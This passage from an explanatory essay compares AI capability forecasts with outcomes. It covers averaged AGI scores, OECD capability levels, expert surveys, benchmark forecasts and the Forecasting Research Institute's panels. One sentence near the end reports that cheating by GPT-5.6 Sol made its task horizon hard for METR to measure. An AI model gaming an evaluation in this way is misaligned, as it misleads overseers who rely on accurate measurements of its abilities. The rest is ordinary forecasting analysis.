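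Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in memory storage, which rises from 0% to 30%. Applying the formula to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores shows how much the choice of summary matters:

| Summary | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

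A modest advance in memory looks minor in the first row but looks like a breakthrough in the next two. The projected timeline also depends on which summary is used. A straight line through the averages for GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100% in early 2029, while a line through the minimums stays at zero because both models have a minimum of zero.

Zeros are a problem for the stricter means. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score. The 15% in the table depends on that choice. Replacing the zero with 1% of the full score would give 39%. In an appendix, Fourati applies the same method within domains, and GPT-4's score for general knowledge drops from 80% to 6.3%. That is a poor description of a model that had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and a zero for culture.

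Fourati argues that 24% is a more realistic score for GPT-5 because it is closer to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ranged from about 10% to 18%. The scores were probably close only because of when they were compared. Forecasters on Metaculus now expect the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, but a score that high wouldn't mean that AI had nearly every ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

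The two sides disagree more about how to describe the remaining distance to AGI than about when it arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, at which point all the summary measures are equal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets their definition as requiring human level across the whole profile, so GPT-5 doesn't qualify, regardless of its average. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the average alongside the stricter measures.

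Whether a planner should look at AI's weakest ability or its average depends on the work. A machine that runs a household needs all of its abilities at once, so the weakest may determine whether it is useful. An office with hundreds of separate tasks can give AI the ones it does well and keep the rest, so the average is more informative.

### Averaging the OECD's levels

The OECD profiles can give quite different impressions depending on the summary:

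| Profile for 2030 | Average level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2.9 | 2 |
| Simple Robots | 3.1 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | 3.3 | 2 |
| Forgetful AI | 3.3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | 3.7 | 3 |

Digital-Only AI has a higher average than the slowing scenario, but both have a minimum of 2 because robots are equally poor in each. Forgetful AI has the same average and minimum as Digital-Only AI, although it describes AI that can't remember people rather than AI that can't handle objects.

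These averages are also questionable because the levels are ordinal, and nobody knows how large the steps between them are. Digital-Only AI averages higher than the slowing scenario whatever the step sizes, since it scores at least as high in every category and higher in four. But its average would fall below that of Simple Robots if the step from level 2 to level 3 were more than twice as large as the step from 3 to 4. Comparing minimum scores instead of averages avoids this problem, but still assumes that a 2 in manipulation is comparable to a 2 in social interaction.

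*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* has the same difficulty, because it scores each domain as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the scores. Using percentages doesn't solve the problem, even though they look more like real quantities. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. The essay makes a similar point about Epoch's index, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. So Hendrycks and colleagues' 57% doesn't show that AI is 57% of the way to AGI in time, effort or usefulness.

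### AI research as a shared cause

Categories can also advance together when an outside factor speeds up all of them. The most important candidate is AI that helps build better AI. According to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems have already produced improved algorithms for data centres, chip designs and AI training.

The size of the effect was disputed in 2025. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic suggests the effect has since become large there, though outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

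AI's help with research should benefit the digital categories before robotics. An AI system can propose a change to a language model's training, write the code and test the result, all within a data centre. For a robot, someone still has to build the hardware, put the test objects back in place and run the next trial. Computing power and energy could limit the gains in both cases.

Robots could eventually speed up their own development too. Capable humanoids could help assemble more robots, build factories and produce training data. Epoch AI expects this to start once many capable robots are already at work. It estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace they would make about a million in 2028, though many might not be capable enough to help.

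The results of general-purpose models in *RoboColosseum* suggest that some digital progress carries over to robots. AI systems that program better could also improve simulators. But progress in one category can also slow another, since a company with limited computing power may train its models harder on mathematics and leave less for robotics.

A single correlation for all nine categories is therefore too simple. A more realistic model might treat the seven non-physical categories as one group that moves together and the two physical categories as another. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of reaching level 4. If the groups are independent, there is a 25% chance that both reach it and a 25% chance that only the non-physical group does. If the correlation between the groups is 0.5, the chance that both reach it rises to 33%, and the chance that only the non-physical group does falls to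 17%.

The probabilities are only illustrative, but under either assumption there is a substantial chance that software will be excellent while robots are poor. AI-assisted research would probably raise that chance, which strengthens the case for adding this combination to the OECD's fastest scenario.

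## How earlier forecasts by category turned out

Researchers were forecasting AI one ability at a time long before the OECD wrote its scenarios for 2030. Only a few of these forecasts gave dates or scores for separate abilities, but some of the dates have now passed.

### Four areas of ability in 2014

Stuart Elliott's *Anticipating a Luddite Revival* (2014), in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, used an early method similar to the OECD's. Elliott wanted to know which jobs computers and robots might take over in the next few decades. He reasoned that a new capability appears in research articles long before most employers adopt it, so research at the time could indicate what workplaces would use later.

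He sampled articles from 2003 to 2012 in AI Magazine and IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine. He sorted the systems they described into language (15 articles), reasoning (21), vision (22) and movement (17), with some systems in more than one area. He also noted each system's limits to guard against too much optimism.

Elliott then used the O*NET job ratings, which have a seven-point scale with example tasks at levels 2, 4 and 6. He judged the research systems to be roughly at level 4 in all four areas. About 81% of American jobs needed no more than that. If technology took over those jobs, he wrote, employment would have to grow enormously in health care, education, science, engineering and law. He thought AI might reach level 6 after several more decades of research.

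In language and reasoning, AI in 2026 is far beyond the systems Elliott described. Those systems could typically process a few pages of text, while recent models can process several novels at once. Movement has changed much less. One robot in Elliott's sample fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment, and another used websites to work out how to make pancakes from a packet. In 2026, robots still failed at most of the unfamiliar tasks in the *RoboColosseum* trials.

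Driving fits his reasoning best. The earlier articles mentioned a car that drove itself in the desert, and about two decades later Waymo had driverless taxis in 14 cities.

Elliott put all four areas at the same level and so missed the difference that matters most today. One likely reason is that research articles show what a system managed to do, but often give little evidence of how reliably it would do it elsewhere. Reliability matters a lot for a robot in somebody's kitchen. The OECD's later rule that AI must perform consistently at a level addresses this problem. Another reason is that O*NET's levels describe how demanding a task is for people, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

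Elliott's expectation about jobs is harder to judge, because recent measures differ on how exposed analytical jobs are to AI. He gave no separate dates for his four areas, and the two decades the article covers don't end until 2034, so nobody can score his projection for accuracy, a weakness it shares with the OECD's scenarios.

### The milestones of 2016

Two years later, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, each a specific thing that it might learn to do (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016.

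Some respondents named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated its chance of being feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The forecast dates in this table are counted from mid-2016, and some outcomes are a matter of judgement.

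| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | An AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Apparently not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Apparently not met |
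| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | Early 2025 | An AI beat a standard human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | Early 2026 | Probably met by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Almost certainly met |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Partly met, since people still mostly choose the problems |

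The researchers expected the laundry milestone first, then LEGO, the essay and the Putnam. The essay came first and the Putnam second, with laundry and LEGO still to come. Of the six possible pairs of milestones, five can already be put in order, and the researchers got only one of those right, the essay before the Putnam.

The Putnam row is an inference from other results. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved research-level problems in 2026, so a contest for undergraduates should now be within reach. That makes the forecast about 25 years too late. The laundry row also involves some judgement. Figure's humanoids can fold towels in unfamiliar homes, but not reliably, and the milestone requires folding clothes as fast as someone who does it for a living.

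A random subset of respondents considered each milestone, and only 30 people answered about laundry and 42 about the essay. The predicted order therefore comes from comparing different groups, and no individual necessarily expected laundry to come before essays.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents who named a year expected it about 29% sooner than those who gave probabilities, after allowing for differences such as region and seniority. The 29% figure is for this overall question, but the researchers saw a similar effect in all their forecasts. The way they asked could explain why a milestone arrived a year or two early or late, but not a 24-year error on the Putnam.

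The respondents' expertise might explain some of the error on robots. They worked in machine learning, and few of them may have tried to make a robot handle clothes. Roboticists in a separate survey by Toby Walsh gave a median of 2065 for human-level AI, fairly close to the 2061 that other AI experts gave. But Grace and colleagues noted that groups of experts who agree on that date might still disagree about other things, such as when robots will be able to do laundry.

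### Later surveys

Researchers have since brought many of their dates forward. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By September 2026, AI agents could reportedly complete software tasks about a working week long, so this milestone has probably come early.

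The surveys also asked researchers when AI could produce a new song that listeners couldn't tell from the work of a popular musician. The 2016 forecast for a similar milestone was 2027, and the 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance of reaching it by 2028. Expectations for songs seem to have changed little, even as AI was improving quickly at writing text.

The newest survey in the series came out in September 2026, but the organisers, AI Impacts, collected the answers in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The organisers think people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals used to find participants.

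These are the years in which each survey's respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Nobody can check these dates yet, but all three revisions moved the date earlier, by a total of 19 years. If forecasters had made full use of what they knew, each revision would have been as likely to move the date later as earlier. The pattern suggests that researchers were slow to react to progress, although each survey reached a different group of people and there were only three revisions.

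No single forecast date is very reliable, because the answer can depend on whether the question asks about tasks or jobs. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their date for machines doing every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. The organisers couldn't fully explain the gap, and Grace and colleagues had found an even larger one in 2016. Forecasts for a single category, such as robotics, could have the same problem.

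### Four benchmarks, four errors

Benchmarks avoid many of these arguments because they produce a score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would have achieved by 30 June in each of the next four years.

Two of the benchmarks used text. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, from high-school to professional level. The others used images. In Something Something v2, the AI has to identify what is happening in short video clips, and in the robust version of CIFAR-10, it has to identify what is in a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

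| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | 1.6 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | 1.1 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | 0.8 |

The last column compares the odds of a correct answer, which makes scores near the middle of the range easier to compare with scores near the ends. On either measure, the forecasters were badly wrong about mathematics, moderately wrong about general knowledge and nearly right about video. Robust image recognition was the only benchmark on which AI did worse than they expected.

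When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark in early 2021, the best model scored about 7%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, and the researchers thought substantial progress would need new algorithms. The forecasters expected AI to reach 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold. A Google model scored 50.3% in mid-2022, about three years ahead of that forecast.

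The forecasters had also given ranges around their most likely scores. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt writes that the results were in the far right tail of their predicted distributions. The ranges were therefore too narrow as well as too low. He adds that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

A one-year forecast for four tests, none of which involved a robot, provides little evidence about whole categories. Robust CIFAR-10 is an unusual vision benchmark because someone is trying to make the system fail, so a disappointing score on it is weak evidence about ordinary vision.

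### Reading and arithmetic tests for adults

The OECD has previously used a method similar to the one behind its nine indicators. Its Survey of Adult Skills measures adults' reading and number skills for everyday situations. In 2016 the OECD asked experts to judge which of the survey's test questions AI could answer, and it repeated the exercise in 2021. The experts based their judgments on the questions and didn't test a particular system.

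According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the 2021 judgements implied that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The numeracy range is wide even though it describes AI at the time of the assessment, and a projection would look quite different depending on which end it started from.

The experts expected AI to be able to solve both tests completely by 2026, according to Media & Learning's *OECD report warns of education falling behind technology in new publication*.

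That forecast was probably about right, or slightly cautious. The leading models of 2026 read long documents and solve mathematics far beyond what most adults learn, so they should do the reading and arithmetic easily. Their performance on pictures is less certain, since GPT-6 Astra still makes counting mistakes that people rarely make. "Completely" is also a strict standard, because one misread diagram would be enough to miss it. Without a current model's results on the actual tests, one can say only that AI is at or near the level the experts expected.

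They made this forecast in the same year that Hypermind's forecasters so badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The results may differ because the OECD asked about ordinary adult skills that AI had partly mastered, whereas MATH required an ability that AI had barely begun to show. The five-year deadline also left a lot of room for error, since the forecast that AI would solve both tests by 2026 would still count as correct if it could solve them by 2024.

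### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs surveys that compare experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament with 172 questions, mostly about risks to humanity. One question was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

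A forecaster who gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 2.3% chance should expect about two of them to happen. With 172 questions, a few surprises are normal, and people remember the most striking one. But this surprise went in the same direction as the error on MATH three years earlier.

FRI now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them for the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers:

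| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months, the rate the OECD assumed for its 2030 projection. Recent measurements at the time pointed to a doubling about every four months, which would have given 6.4 hours.

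On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left, AI had already passed the public's forecast for December and covered most of the distance to the other two forecasts.

GPT-6 Astra has probably passed all three. Its 50% horizon in September was reportedly about a working week. If success falls with task length at METR's usual rate, its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, or eight hours. In that case, AI in 2026 reached the level that the median expert expected around 2030. This estimate relies on a second-hand figure and on a rate that METR measured mostly on shorter tasks, so it is too rough to settle whether AI has reached eight hours, but it is hard to reconcile with 3.4 hours.

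Anyone who scores the panel's forecast will also have to decide how to treat cheating, which made it so hard for METR to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. FRI's forecasters therefore had to predict both AI's ability and, implicitly, how METR would measure it.

The panel's answers also differ widely from person to person. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Some individual forecasts may therefore have been much more accurate than the median of 3.4 hours.

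### Whether the errors follow a pattern

Forecasters may underestimate AI's progress with text and overestimate its progress with physical tasks. The essay, MATH, MMLU and mathematical olympiad results all came sooner or were higher than forecasters expected, while the laundry and LEGO tasks are late. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 64.

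These results aren't independent. The text results mostly have the same cause: language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Both robot milestones come from one survey and require skilled hands. It would be fairer to count two surprises, one about language models and one about robots. If each were a coin toss, the two would match any given pattern a quarter of the time.

The date of the check also distorts the comparison. A check in 2026 can show that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. Milestones with distant forecast dates, such as the Putnam, can therefore only add to the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI. The sizes of the errors are misleading for the same reason. The Putnam forecast is already off by 24 years, while the laundry forecast can be off by at most about five years so far, because only that much time has passed since 2022.

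A fairer test would use only the milestones that were due by now. Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected 20 of the 32 within ten years, which means by mid-2026. A panel could judge all 20 by the original wording and compare the errors for text, games, vision and robots. The forecast dates have passed for five milestones in the table above. The two physical ones are late, and the other three were early or roughly on time. That fits the pattern, but the five were hand-picked and may not represent all 20.

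Strict wording may account for some of the apparent delay in robotics. The laundry milestone requires human speed as well as quality, and the LEGO milestone covers any set, while the essay milestone requires only a high grade. A milestone for a robot that folds towels slowly would have been met much sooner, and one for an essay that moves its readers might still be unmet. To compare categories, a forecaster would need similarly strict milestones in each. These are difficult to set for the same reason that the OECD's levels are hard to compare across scales.

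Some evidence doesn't fit a simple division between text and physical tasks. The errors on Steinhardt's vision benchmarks were small and went in opposite directions. An earlier review of AI forecasts on Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Naam argues that the original version of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can do inside companies such as OpenAI.

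Naam's criticism suggests a narrower pattern. Forecasters most underestimated AI's progress on exams and competitions, where the problems are clearly stated and someone can check the answers. The OECD's software projection for 2030, which already looks too low, is also based on tasks of this kind. No comparable record exists for open-ended writing, social skills or learning from experience, so an office that wants to know when AI will handle difficult clients can't adjust its estimate by the error in the mathematics forecasts.

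Even the narrower pattern could mislead if applied mechanically. The 2016 respondents didn't know that robots would lag so far behind language models, but the experts who advised the OECD in 2025 did, and they already expected physical abilities to improve more slowly. Pushing back their dates for robots because the 2016 dates were too early would correct the same mistake twice. The errors in earlier forecasts' ranges are a safer guide. Hypermind's forecasters allowed too little for a sudden jump in mathematics one year ahead, so a forecaster looking four years ahead in robotics should leave plenty of room on both sides of the estimate.
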